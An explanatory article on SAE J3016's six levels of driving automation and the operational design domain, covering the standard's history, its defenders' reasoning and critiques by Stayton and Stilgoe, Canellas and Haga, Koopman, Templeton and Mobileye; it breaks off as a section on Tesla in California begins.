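# Operational design domains and levels of driving automation: how the limits of a driving system's authority are set, watched and widened

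## The driving task, the six levels and the operational design domain

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to perform part or all of the driving of a road vehicle on a sustained basis. It ranges from adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a gap behind the vehicle in front, to taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Manufacturers build automated driving systems to drive without a human only within limits, which engineers, regulators and lawyers describe with two ideas. The levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, set out which parts of driving the system performs and which remain with a person. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work, such as the type of road, the place, the speed, the weather and the time of day.

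The usual definitions of both come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. It first issued J3016 in January 2014, largely adopting a scheme that the German Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before and adding a Level 5. The first edition used the term "driving modes", which the ODD later replaced because the older term left out many relevant conditions. SAE wrote the April 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a twin text. A successor is in preparation. The revision began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a notice from the German standards body DIN.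 The British standards catalogue lists the twin text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. J3016 defines terms but imposes no requirements, and its use is voluntary.

### One trip, four features

SAE International illustrates the levels with a single vehicle that has a Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 valet parking feature. Mercedes-Benz has sold something close to it. Mercedes-Benz (2023) classes its adaptive cruise control, Active Distance Assist DISTRONIC, as Level 1 and also offers Level 2 features. newmobility.news' *Germany allows Mercedes to drive autonomously up to 95 kph* (2024) lists Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, as an option on the S-Class and EQS from €5,950. Bosch's *World first* announced Level 4 valet parking for certain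 versions of the same two models, in one garage at Stuttgart Airport.

Suppose a woman drives a car with all four features to the airport. She leaves home at Level 0, doing everything herself. On a faster road she switches on the adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead while she steers. On the motorway she engages the assistant, which steers within the lane and controls the speed, but she must still watch the road. When the traffic becomes dense, she engages the traffic-jam feature. It does all of the driving, and she may look away as long as she takes over when it alerts her. The feature works only in dense traffic, so it alerts her when the jam clears, and she drives the remaining kilometres herself. At the garage she gets out and taps an app on her phone, and the car drives to its parking space with nobody inside.

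She could give her car's level as any number from 0 to 4 and be right about some part of the morning, because the feature in use changed and her job changed with it. SAE International therefore states in the scope of the document that the level is that of the feature engaged at the time. It calls her car a "conventional vehicle" because a person has to drive it for part of every trip, and admits that the label may seem odd for something that can park itself. All four features are "sub-trip" features, meaning that they cover part of the journey and a human covers the rest.

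The term "Level 3 car" is therefore imprecise in most cases. Assigning a level to the vehicle does little harm when it has been built for driverless operation on every trip, because the feature and the vehicle then have the same level. Driverless taxis are the familiar example, and Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, assigns the level to the cars of the American operator Waymo.

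### What counts as driving

The levels divide up the task of driving, so that task needs a definition. SAE International borrows one from the psychologist J. A. Michon, who in 1985 proposed splitting driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort is trip planning, such as deciding whether to go to the airport, when to leave and which route to take. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as deciding to overtake a lorry, choosing a speed or checking the mirrors before moving over for an exit. Operational effort consists of split-second reactions that a practised driver hardly notices, such as the small corrections that keep a car in its lane.

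The dynamic driving task is all of the tactical and operational work, in real time, and none of the strategic work. It has six subtasks:

1. controlling sideways motion by steering;
2. controlling forward motion by accelerating and braking;
3. monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
4. carrying out that response;
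5. planning manoeuvres;
6. making the vehicle conspicuous, with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

Engineers call subtasks 3 and 4 together "object and event detection and response", which means that a person or a system has to watch and react.

A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task continuously, both during and between the events it responds to. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify, because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. SAE International excludes lane keeping assistance for the same reason. Ordinary cruise control does not qualify either, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does, without responding to outside events. A car with nothing beyond these features is at Level 0.

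At Level 1 the system either steers (subtask 1) or controls speed (subtask 2), but not both at once, and it does only the detection that subtask needs. Adaptive cruise control, for example, detects the vehicle ahead in order to follow it, but the driver has to catch the events it cannot recognise. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but its detection is still incomplete, so the driver must keep watching and reacting. From Level 3 upwards the system performs all six subtasks for as long as it is engaged, and only systems at these levels are automated driving systems in the strict sense.

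These are minimum capabilities, so a Level 2 feature may do much more than hold a lane. Mercedes-Benz's newer Level 2 system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, changes lanes, makes turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). It is still Level 2, even though it looks to a passenger as if it performs the whole driving task, because the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for what happens there. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, gives a rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

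### The six levels

The table sets out who does what while a feature is engaged. "Fallback" means the response when the system fails or leaves its domain.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and reacts | Who is the fallback | Is the domain limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one subtask each | Driver | Driver | Yes |
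| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Yes |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

The columns, read from left to right, can be used to find a feature's level. The first question is whether the feature controls steering, speed or both, and the second is whether it also does all of the watching and reacting. If it does, the next question is whether it provides its own fallback, and if it does that too, the last is whether it is confined to a domain. Each answer either moves the feature up a level or settles its level. Every feature has exactly one level, which is a whole number, so "Level 2.5" has no meaning in this scheme. Nor does "Level 2++", a label some carmakers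 use to sell their better assistants.

The level determines the role of the person in the driver's seat, who is a driver at Levels 0 to 2, a fallback-ready user at Level 3 and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The manufacturer assigns these roles in the design, and bad behaviour does not change them. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is negligent but is still the driver. The level also reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, regardless of its measured performance.

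Levels 3, 4 and 5 are the same in the first two columns of the table. While all goes well, the system does the same work for the woman in the traffic jam as for a passenger in a driverless taxi. Their situations differ when something goes wrong, or when the system can no longer handle the road ahead.

### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

Fallback becomes necessary when a malfunction stops the system from doing its part of the driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves the domain. At Levels 1 and 2, a driver is already watching and resumes the whole task. At Level 3, the system issues a request to intervene, and the fallback-ready user must promptly take over. SAE International specifies that the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, to give that person time. In one of its examples, a traffic-jam feature comes upon a crash scene it cannot negotiate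 and alerts the user, who steers around the wreckage and carries on.

The fallback-ready user does not have to monitor the road but must be receptive. SAE International illustrates the difference with a telephone, which a person can notice ringing without having watched it. The user must also respond to failures they can easily feel, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert comes.

At Levels 4 and 5, the system has to perform the fallback itself by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. How and where the vehicle stops depends on the fault and the surroundings. A driverless car in a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, pull over to the shoulder, park and call for help. With a more serious fault, it might have to stop in its lane. A human performing the fallback can often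 keep driving, an option the system lacks.

A Level 4 system must be able to perform the fallback itself in every case. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because they would need the person on a road without one. Some cars will also stop in their lane if a Level 3 user ignores the request to intervene. SAE International classes this as a "failure mitigation strategy" rather than fallback, since it is a function of the vehicle that takes effect after the user has failed to take over.

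Level 4 can look like Level 3 from the driver's seat. A Level 4 motorway feature may alert the occupant that the exit is near and that somebody will have to drive from there. If the occupant is asleep, the car performs the fallback and stops safely. At Level 3, sleeping through the alert would be dangerous. *Driving Automation Definitions* says that a person needs to drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" at Level 3 and "in order to reach your destination" at Level 4.

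### The operational design domain

SAE International defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of particular road or traffic features. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle that works only on a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a driverless truck that collects parts at a sea port and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, on one prescribed route. A domain can include a geofence, which is a mapped line outside which the system will not operate, as well as non-geographic conditions such as daylight.

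A domain can also require something to be present. Under its 2024 German approval, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway while following another vehicle (Auto Futures, *Mercedes-Benz Increases top Speed of Level 3 Automated Driving in Germany*, 2024). If the vehicle in front turns off, a condition of the domain is no longer met, even if the road, weather and speed have not changed. The valet parking at Stuttgart needs sensors installed in the garage. These sensors, made by Bosch, monitor the driving corridor and send guidance to the car, which uses it to manoeuvre, including on the ramps between floors (Mercedes-Benz, 2022). If they detect an obstacle, the car brakes to a stop and waits until the way is clear.

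Each feature has exactly one domain, which can include many conditions, and it works as designed only when all of them hold at once. For example, a feature that requires dry weather and lane markings is outside its domain on a dry road with no markings. Standards bodies have drawn up taxonomies of the many possible conditions.

ODD exit is the point at which conditions no longer fall within the domain and the system must hand over or stop. In the jam, it came when the traffic cleared, but the point is often less clear. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature whose domain requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps going with the help of its digital map, its other sensors and the vehicle ahead. When they later fade for longer, it requests that the user intervene. Temporary changes like these are not necessarily an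 exit, and the system determines when they call for fallback. So even when a condition is stated plainly, the boundary in practice depends partly on the software's estimate of how long it can operate without that condition being met.

Responsibility for staying inside the domain also depends on the level. Features at Levels 1 and 2 have domains too. Adaptive cruise control, for example, may be meant only for motorways in fair weather. The definitions do not require such a feature to prevent its use elsewhere, and the driver decides whether using it is appropriate. Every Level 3 and Level 4 feature must monitor its own limits while engaged and prevent anyone from engaging it outside them.

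### Two axes

How much of the driving a system does is separate from where it can do it. SAE International calls the two orthogonal, but concedes that its numbered levels collapse them into one for simplicity. A proper description of a feature gives both its level and its domain, a pair known as the usage specification. An example is "Level 4, at low speed, in designated urban centres", which is much more informative than "Level 4" alone. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the pair as the developer's promise to the public about the feature's capabilities.

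The two axes explain why a higher level need not mean a harder engineering problem. Driverless people movers have shuttled between airport terminals for decades, and SAE International counts them as Level 4. They perform the whole driving task and their own fallback. But they run on a fixed course behind physical barriers, so few outside events can affect them. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, among other traffic and in bad weather, can rely on a person to take over, but it has to meet a far higher technical standard.

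Mercedes-Benz's features also have narrower domains at higher levels. Its Level 4 feature began in one parking garage. Its Level 3 feature, Drive Pilot, covered the right-hand lane of German motorways, behind another vehicle. Its Level 2 system has by far the widest domain. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* describes a demonstration on the streets of San Francisco in which the driver enters an address and the car heads there while the driver watches throughout. Buyers seem to have wanted the wide domain. The new S-Class, launched in January 2026, no longer offers Drive Pilot, for which demand had been low, and 凤凰网 names the Level 2 system as its replacement.

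The pattern makes sense because the designer of a Level 2 feature can leave events that the feature fails to recognise to the driver, whereas a Level 4 system has no driver to rely on. It must respond adequately to everything that can happen inside its domain, even if only by stopping safely, and the easiest way to reduce what it must handle is to shrink the domain. A domain may also be narrower than the technology requires, because the manufacturer limits it to places where it expects to make money or to risks it is willing to carry. SAE International allows for both reasons.

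Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 gives the system another part of the work, but the step from Level 4 to Level 5 only removes the limits of the domain. A Level 5 system would drive wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive a conventional vehicle, and would pull over and wait in a white-out or a flood, as a sensible person would. SAE International acknowledges that this might be impossible to achieve if taken literally. The distinction between Levels 4 and 5 still matters to people who cannot drive, because a Level 4 taxi will take them only around its own district, while a Level 5 vehicle would let them make every journey that a licensed driver can now make by car.

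## The case for the SAE levels

J3016's defenders say that the levels specify only which jobs fall to the human and which to the system while a feature is engaged. They do not offer the levels as a measure of how good a system is or how hard it was to build. Their case depends on whether an exact, shared way to describe that division of work is worth having, and on whether the scheme's stricter rules are needed to keep it exact.

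### From five German categories to the 2021 edition

Two public bodies published rival schemes in 2013. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) sorted automation into five categories for a study of its legal consequences. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defined five levels, numbered 0 to 4. SAE International's task force wanted to build on existing work and change only what it had to, and after discussions with BASt it judged that the German categories suited its aims. SAE says that, besides adding Level 5, it adjusted the names, wrote supporting definitions such as those of the dynamic driving task and the minimal risk condition, and arranged the distinctions so that the levels progress in steps. OICA, the international association of carmakers, later aligned its version of the German categories with SAE's levels, including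 Level 5.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith served on the SAE committee with experts from industry and government. His *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* announced the first edition, a 12-page report built around the six levels. The report defined only Levels 3 to 5 in detail, according to *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), a catalogue entry from the American standards institute ANSI.

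The September 2016 edition was more than twice as long as the 2014 edition. SAE International kept the levels' names, numbers and functional distinctions but revised the criteria separating the lower levels. It also made "operational design domain" the preferred term for many uses of "driving mode", which had meant a type of vehicle operation, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling in a jam. By 2021 SAE was advising against using "driving mode" to describe a domain.

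Also in September 2016, NHTSA dropped its own levels and adopted SAE's, as New Atlas reports. Until then, "Level 4" was ambiguous in the United States, because NHTSA used it for "full automation", a name that SAE reserved for Level 5.

A third edition followed in June 2018. That year SAE and ISO also formed a joint working group, which according to SAE International had representatives from nine countries. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, told SAE International's magazine editors in 2021 that ISO wanted the whole industry to use the same terms, and that the previous version contained a fair amount of North American jargon because its main authors were American. The joint text of April 2021 is 41 pages long.

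No edition has followed it. The successor's planned number, ISO/SAE CD TS 22736, marks it as a committee draft of a technical specification.

*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a history SAE published for the document's tenth anniversary, argues that J3016 helped the field to learn as the technology developed. In this account, J3016 first gave engineers common technical terms, then expanded to recognise the human roles, and later took in fleet operations and remote assistance centres. The 2021 edition fits the last stage well, since it defines fleet operations, dispatch and the remote assistant. But the account seems to introduce the human roles too late, because SAE took its categories from a study of legal consequences, so the human's part in the driving mattered from the beginning. Eley and colleagues also acknowledge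 a struggle to accommodate "hybrid visions" of driving automation.

### Four choices and the reasons for them

SAE International says the levels are meant to clarify the role of any human driver, settle questions of scope when people write laws and standards, provide a framework for technical requirements, and make communication clear and stable. Four rules about how the levels work follow from these purposes, and each has puzzled or annoyed readers.

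The rule that the manufacturer's design intent determines a feature's level is probably the hardest to accept, because it seems to let companies rate their own systems. SAE's reason is that nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively verify the level. For example, a Level 3 system may also manage the fallback most of the time, so an observer who sees a car pull over safely a thousand times cannot tell whether it is Level 3 or Level 4. Seeing it fail once does not settle the matter either, because the failure might be a defect in a Level 4 system or the expected limit of a Level 3 one. The observer would need to know what the engineers intended to build.

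The rule has some odd-looking results. A Level 5 system would not drop to Level 4 because it met a road it could not drive. A Level 4 system on a test vehicle remains Level 4 even though a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. If the level depended on whether a test driver was present, the same software would change from Level 2 to Level 4 when the driver got out, and a law on testing automated driving systems would not cover the cars it was meant for.

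In a slide presentation, Smith says that a level is a promise to the public, and that a trustworthy company keeps it. A company can make that promise falsely, but Wendling says in the interview with SAE International that selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3 exposes a company to serious liability, and that its competitors are likely to call it out. These risks are a reasonable check on companies that claim too high a level. They do much less to stop a company from claiming too low a level, for instance to avoid the duties that a law imposes at Level 3 and above.

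The levels are also nominal, meaning that the numbers name categories without ranking them. SAE International says that they imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, as the airport people mover, at Level 4 on its fenced track, shows. This is in some tension with SAE's remark that it arranged the levels as a progression in steps. The two are consistent if the steps count only how much of the driving the system takes over, but a reader who sees the digits 0 to 5 has to be told that.

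A feature also cannot have two levels at once. SAE gives the example of a feature for dense, slow motorway traffic, which could not be both Level 3 and Level 4 because the system either can perform the fallback whenever it is needed or relies on the person to do so at least sometimes.

The ban on fractional levels has the same basis. A Level 3 feature that can stop itself safely in most foreseeable conditions is still Level 3, not a "partial" Level 4. The best argument for this is that someone who will have to take over in one case out of fifty does not know beforehand which case it will be, and so must stay receptive through all fifty. The system can improve by degrees without changing that duty, so a label of 3.8 might describe the engineering fairly but would not show whether the person could go to sleep.

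Wendling made the same point about "Level 2-Plus". A maker cannot say that the vehicle does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up", she said, because a system that needs constant attention is not an automated driving system. Her example was Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free motorway feature. It does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so a camera checks that the driver is attentive, and the feature switches off if the driver is not.

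### How a taxonomy without requirements can be useful

SAE International describes J3016 as "a convention based upon reasoned agreement". Its definitions set conditions for using a term. For example, a driverless vehicle that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback does not meet the definition of Level 4, and its maker should call it Level 3. SAE adds that this does not imply that the vehicle is "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

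J3016 gives lawmakers a set of roles to which they can attach their own legal duties. For example, a legislature that expects cars with Level 3 features could keep its ban on holding a phone at the wheel for drivers, which covers Levels 0 to 2, and exempt the fallback-ready user while still requiring that user to stay awake. Another legislature could keep the ban for both. The definitions do not favour either policy, and they allow each to be stated in a sentence.

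A harder legal problem is that traffic codes place most duties on a driver, while J3016 recognises no human driver inside a car whose automated driving system is engaged. Smith points to the solution in the Uniform Law Commission's Automated Operation of Vehicles Act. The commission drafts model laws for US states. The act creates the role of "automated driving provider", filled by a company that identifies itself to the state government and represents that the vehicle can comply with the vehicle code. The provider is the legal driver from the start of automated operation until a human driver intentionally ends it. Law reform bodies in Britain and Australia have used a similar concept, the "automated driving system entity".

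A rule like this depends on knowing when automated operation begins, and J3016's line between Levels 2 and 3 is one way to define that. But the legislature still decides who has which legal duties. SAE International says its roles refer to technical, not legal, aspects of operating a vehicle, so a state could make the occupant legally responsible for some things even at Level 4.

The same concern with law explains some of J3016's word choices. It avoids "autonomous" partly because some US state laws have used the word for roughly everything from Level 3 up, while ordinary usage ranges from Level 5 alone to all the levels. It avoids saying who has "control" of the car because "control", "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can have different legal meanings, none of them close to an engineer's control loop. This follows Smith, who argued in 2015 that engineers and lawyers should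 share a language, and advised anyone using "control" to "first describe the control system they actually intend".

Engineers use the roles in a similar way. Wendling told SAE International that one of the hardest issues in the 2021 revision was the remote person who helps a driverless car. Her example is a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car signals the operations centre. If a person there steers it around with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car's system is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the system is Level 4. The two might look identical from the pavement, but remote driving needs a video and control link that works in practically real time, and remote assistance does not. The definitions do not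 specify the link, but designers can use them to determine which case they are designing for.

Wendling calls J3016 "sort of the 'Constitution'" of driving automation because it sets the fundamentals and leaves other SAE committees to define terms in their own areas. Committees working on system architecture and vehicle manoeuvres were doing so when she spoke. A more recent case is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), which uses J3016's definition of the driving task.

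She also replies to people who dislike the whole scheme. She concedes that it "could be other than it is", but says that it is comprehensive and coherent, and that without it they could not even be having the argument. This is a good defence of having some common vocabulary, and the two meanings of "Level 4" before 2016 show the problem with not having one. It is a weaker defence of these six categories in particular, since any coherent scheme that everyone adopted would bring the same benefit. A defence of these six has to show that the allocation of roles is the right thing to classify.

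### What the defenders concede

J3016 combines level and domain in one list, and SAE International admits that it also covers the two unequally. Because possible domains vary so widely, the document covers the attributes that might define one less fully than the roles of user and system. It therefore gives little help to anyone who has to specify a domain.

A level also does not measure safety. SAE states that the taxonomy implies no judgment of a system's performance. Levels are assigned by design intent, so a careful Level 4 taxi and a dangerous one are both Level 4, and a regulator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

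In *Professor Bryant Walker Smith's Answers*, a set of written answers to questions on transport policy, Smith observes that much of the discussion of automated driving is about the roles of humans and machines, and asks for attention to the concentration and distribution of power as well. This points to a further limit of the SAE levels, which are built on roles and do not cover power.

The defenders are least consistent about whom J3016 is for. Its guiding principles include being useful in "media, and public discourse", but Wendling told SAE International that it is an engineering standard, "not really aimed at the general public", and that "you sort of have to be a geek" to follow how the definitions fit together. There is a one-page chart for everyone else. The committee tried to make a purely pictorial version with professional help, but gave up because nobody found a correct way to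 draw how the system detects and responds to events, the part of driving that separates Level 2 from Level 3.

The chart instead relies on wording that PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, still uses. With lower-level features engaged, "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals, and with higher-level ones, "you are not driving", even in the driver's seat. The two phrases mark the division between Levels 2 and 3, where Wendling said the committee was trying to draw "a very bright line".

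## The case against the SAE levels

Several of J3016's critics support its sharp line between Levels 2 and 3 but think the six numbers hide it. Others object to how the levels divide the work between driver and machine, or to the rule that the manufacturer's intentions determine which side of the line its product falls on.

### Numbers that look like a ladder

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argued that the SAE levels were meant to give engineers clarity but now benefit technology developers far more than the public. The two social researchers had spent three years interviewing and working with the people who build these systems. In their view, numbering the levels 0 to 5 encourages people to believe that automation advances in a straight line, that each step replaces some human work, and that more is better. Level 5 then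 becomes the obvious goal, they argued, and developers concentrate on the car's own sensors, data and computing power. They neglect other improvements that might do as much good, such as detailed maps, links between vehicles and better-equipped roads.

Stayton and Stilgoe compare two Level 4 systems. Waymo's minivans drove on public roads in Arizona, while the shuttles at London's Heathrow Airport ran slowly on their own infrastructure, away from the public. A city planner who knew only that both were Level 4 would know almost nothing about what either could do for a city. Stayton and Stilgoe also cite London's Docklands Light Railway, which has run without drivers on board since 1987. Its automation is simple, and it works because the designers tightly constrained the surroundings. They would therefore drop the numbers and describe each system by the conditions it needs, including the road,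 the digital infrastructure and the behaviour of other road users. They mention one such scheme, from the INFRAMIX project, which grades stretches of road by their connectivity.

SAE International answers that the levels are nominal, labels rather than a ranking. Stayton and Stilgoe reply that people do not read numbered categories that way. They are probably right, since the disclaimer is in a 41-page document, while headlines and brochures give only the number. Plain names would have avoided the problem. The critics' argument about consequences is weaker, because their interviews and examples do not show that cities, investors or regulators would have chosen differently under another scheme. Part of their remedy is already in J3016, whose usage specification pairs every level with its conditions, though companies and journalists seldom quote the conditions.

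### What the machine leaves over

Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a barrier on a Californian highway. Tesla said Huang knew that Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was imperfect, and that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga (2020), who had both studied how people work with automation in aviation and the military, rejected this defence in *Unsafe At Any Level*. They argued that the way Level 2 divides the driving between driver and system made such crashes foreseeable.

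Canellas and Haga compare a Level 2 driver to someone working with a teammate who has the only copy of the instructions. The teammate may at some point be unable to continue, and the other person must then finish the job immediately, without notice, and take all the blame if it fails. They argue that engineers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to the human, a practice known as leftover allocation, without asking whether the remaining tasks make up a job that a person can do.

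In this case the driver's remaining task is mostly monitoring, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep that up for long periods. A driver who only monitors loses track of the situation and has too little to do for most of the trip but far too much in an emergency. The driver also comes to trust the machine's judgment even when other signs contradict it, and over time loses the skill to take over. J3016 also makes the driver responsible for deciding when it is appropriate to use the feature. Canellas and Haga doubt that drivers can judge this, because much of what the decision depends on is hidden inside the system. They also conclude that a designer could be liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic link between such accidents and a precaution the designer failed to take.

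J3016's defenders can reply that a taxonomy is not an instruction to build a car this way. A car can be Level 2 with or without a camera that checks the driver's attention, and nothing in the definition prevents a maker from including one. Thomas Sheridan, who originated levels of automation in 1978 in work on undersea vehicles, has said that he never meant them to prescribe designs. Canellas and Haga quote him in support of their own case because he also thinks the levels used for driving do not suit driving.

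The reply works for the definitions but not for how regulators have used them. Canellas and Haga note that Level 2 was the highest level that many American states allowed without formal regulation. The category that depends most on human vigilance therefore got the lightest rules. This is the more damaging part of their argument, and it is a criticism of lawmakers. The research on vigilance would apply to the same cars whatever their category was called.

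### Koopman's four modes

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the levels describe automation from an engineer's point of view, while the public needs the driver's. They also leave out safety tasks other than driving, such as making sure children wear seat belts. His *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* (2022) replaces the levels with four modes, each specifying what the human has to do and who is responsible for safety.

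| Koopman's mode | The human's job | Who is responsible for safety | Nearest SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Drives, and keeps steering throughout | The driver, as in an ordinary car | 0 and 1, except features that steer continuously |
| Supervised automation | Watches the road, makes the turns and handles whatever the system cannot | The driver, unless the vehicle is defective | 2, for lane-following only |
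| Autonomous operation | None | The vehicle's automation | 4 and 5 |
| Vehicle testing | A trained safety driver supervises and corrects | The organisation running the test | None of its own |

The last column is an approximation. In 2022 Koopman chose not to map the modes to the SAE levels, arguing that doing so would import baggage from the SAE scheme that could compromise safety. An earlier version, in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021), did include a mapping. It had a fifth mode, in which the car does all the driving but a responsible person on board still looks after passengers, cargo and the aftermath of a crash. It grouped Level 3 with most of Level 2 under supervision.

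Koopman describes the Level 3 driver as responsible for monitoring the vehicle and taking over, possibly with no notice, whereas J3016 does not require the fallback-ready user to monitor the road. Koopman's 2022 rules go further and forbid any design that forces a human to take control, which excludes Level 3 features that depend on a takeover.

Koopman judges that ordinary drivers cannot safely supervise a car that makes its own turns at intersections, and he would class such a car as either a test vehicle or a defective product. He calls this his best estimate and admits that it may be controversial. On his view, the Mercedes-Benz system that drives through San Francisco under its driver's supervision would need a trained safety driver, whereas under J3016 it is an ordinary Level 2 feature.

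Koopman's modes therefore include a safety judgment that J3016 leaves out. Supervised automation must have effective driver monitoring, and ordinary drivers using it must have a safety record at least as good as they would without automated steering. Legislators might well prefer this because the categories then impose duties. But nobody could be sure which mode a new car belonged to until it had a safety record, whereas an engineer can assign a J3016 level before the car leaves the factory.

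The public versions of the levels address part of the complaint. SAE International's 2021 chart has a row on what the human in the driver's seat has to do, which for the lower levels is to supervise constantly. NHTSA has restated the levels as duties, with "You drive, you monitor" under each of Levels 0 to 2. It has also renamed Level 2 "Additional Driver Assistance", which suggests that it, too, saw a problem with describing the level to drivers as "partial driving automation".

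### One scale for two technologies

The most serious charge comes from Brad Templeton, who took part in Google's early self-driving project. In 2018, after fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles, he argued that the levels play a small but real part in such deaths (*NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, on his blog 4brad).

Templeton thinks it is a mistake to define a self-driving car by what the human does in it, and compares this to defining the "horseless carriage" by the role of the horse. He thinks it was a worse mistake to put driver assistance and robocars on one scale, as if the first grew into the second. Carmakers liked the single scale because their expertise was in driver assistance. Yet when Nevada was writing the first law on self-driving cars, the same companies insisted that it should not cover their own products. The levels also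 did not arrive in order. By his account, a driverless Level 4 shuttle went on sale before Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot, and Audi announced a Level 3 feature after both.

The levels could contribute to deaths because drivers who think of Autopilot as a lower grade of self-driving car may watch the road less carefully. Templeton adds that this confusion also harms real robocar projects, because the public blames them for crashes in cars that were never meant to drive themselves. He would move Levels 0 to 2 into a separate document and replace Levels 3 to 5 with a short list of operating domains, such as highways, fast city streets and slow ones. The Drive's *The Language of Self-Driving Cars Is Dangerous* makes a similar proposal, with one category for vehicles that need no human input but work only in certain places and another for systems that work almost anywhere with human help.

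SAE International could answer that J3016 and the public chart already separate driver support features from automated driving features. That leaves Templeton's objection to the shared numbering, which he says SAE qualified in J3016's second edition partly at his urging. His evidence for the effect on drivers is weak, and he concedes that much of the blame lies elsewhere, including with carmakers.

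Events since 2018 have also weakened his case against defining cars by the human's role. At that time he could point out that Autopilot ignored stop signs and red lights, so anyone in a city would soon notice that it was not a robocar. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that by August 2026 some owners left nearly all their driving to Tesla's later software while remaining legally responsible for all of it. A passenger in such a car may see no difference from a robocar. The important difference is the driver's duty to watch, and J3016's definitions are based on it.

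### The industry's own terms

Companies have also found the levels inconvenient, and some have made up their own, such as "Level 2+" and its variants. Level 2 covers both a feature that holds a lane on a motorway and one that drives across a city, and makers of the second want buyers to know the difference. J3016 expresses this difference through the domain, which is too detailed for a badge. The plus sign encourages drivers to believe their car is more capable than it is, and Koopman warns in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that drivers who believe this may stop paying continuous attention. He also warns that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the distinction between supervised Level 2 and driverless Level 4.

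Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, went further and published its own vocabulary in *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles*. Its terms distinguish systems that require the driver's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, those that require only the eyes, those that require neither, and those with no driver. The J3016 levels do not depend on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, so a hands-on and a hands-off assistant are both Level 2, although the driver notices the difference at once.

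The two schemes differ on eyes-off driving. Mobileye considers it unsafe that J3016 lets a Level 3 system stop in its lane in an emergency, and it requires an eyes-off system to complete a proper minimal risk manoeuvre. A qualified driver must still sit in the driver's seat, but only to resolve problems that arise when the car is standing still, such as a deadlock with other traffic or a police officer directing cars by hand. In a robotaxi, a remote operator does that job. Under SAE's definitions, a car that can always reach a minimal risk condition on its own is Level 4, so Mobileye's eyes-off car seems to qualify, even though a driver must be on hand to finish the trip. Drivers can see more directly from Mobileye's terms what they have to do, but the terms are less clear about who the fallback is, which a regulator would want to know.

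### Tesla in California

The most consequential criticism concerns the rule that a manufacturer's design intent determines the level. Canellas and Haga argue that this rule adds to the ambiguity drivers face. Koopman describes a "Level 2 loophole" in which a company puts a human behind the wheel of an immature self-driving system, calls the system Level 2 because the human is supervising, and tests it on public roads without following the rules that begin at Level 3.

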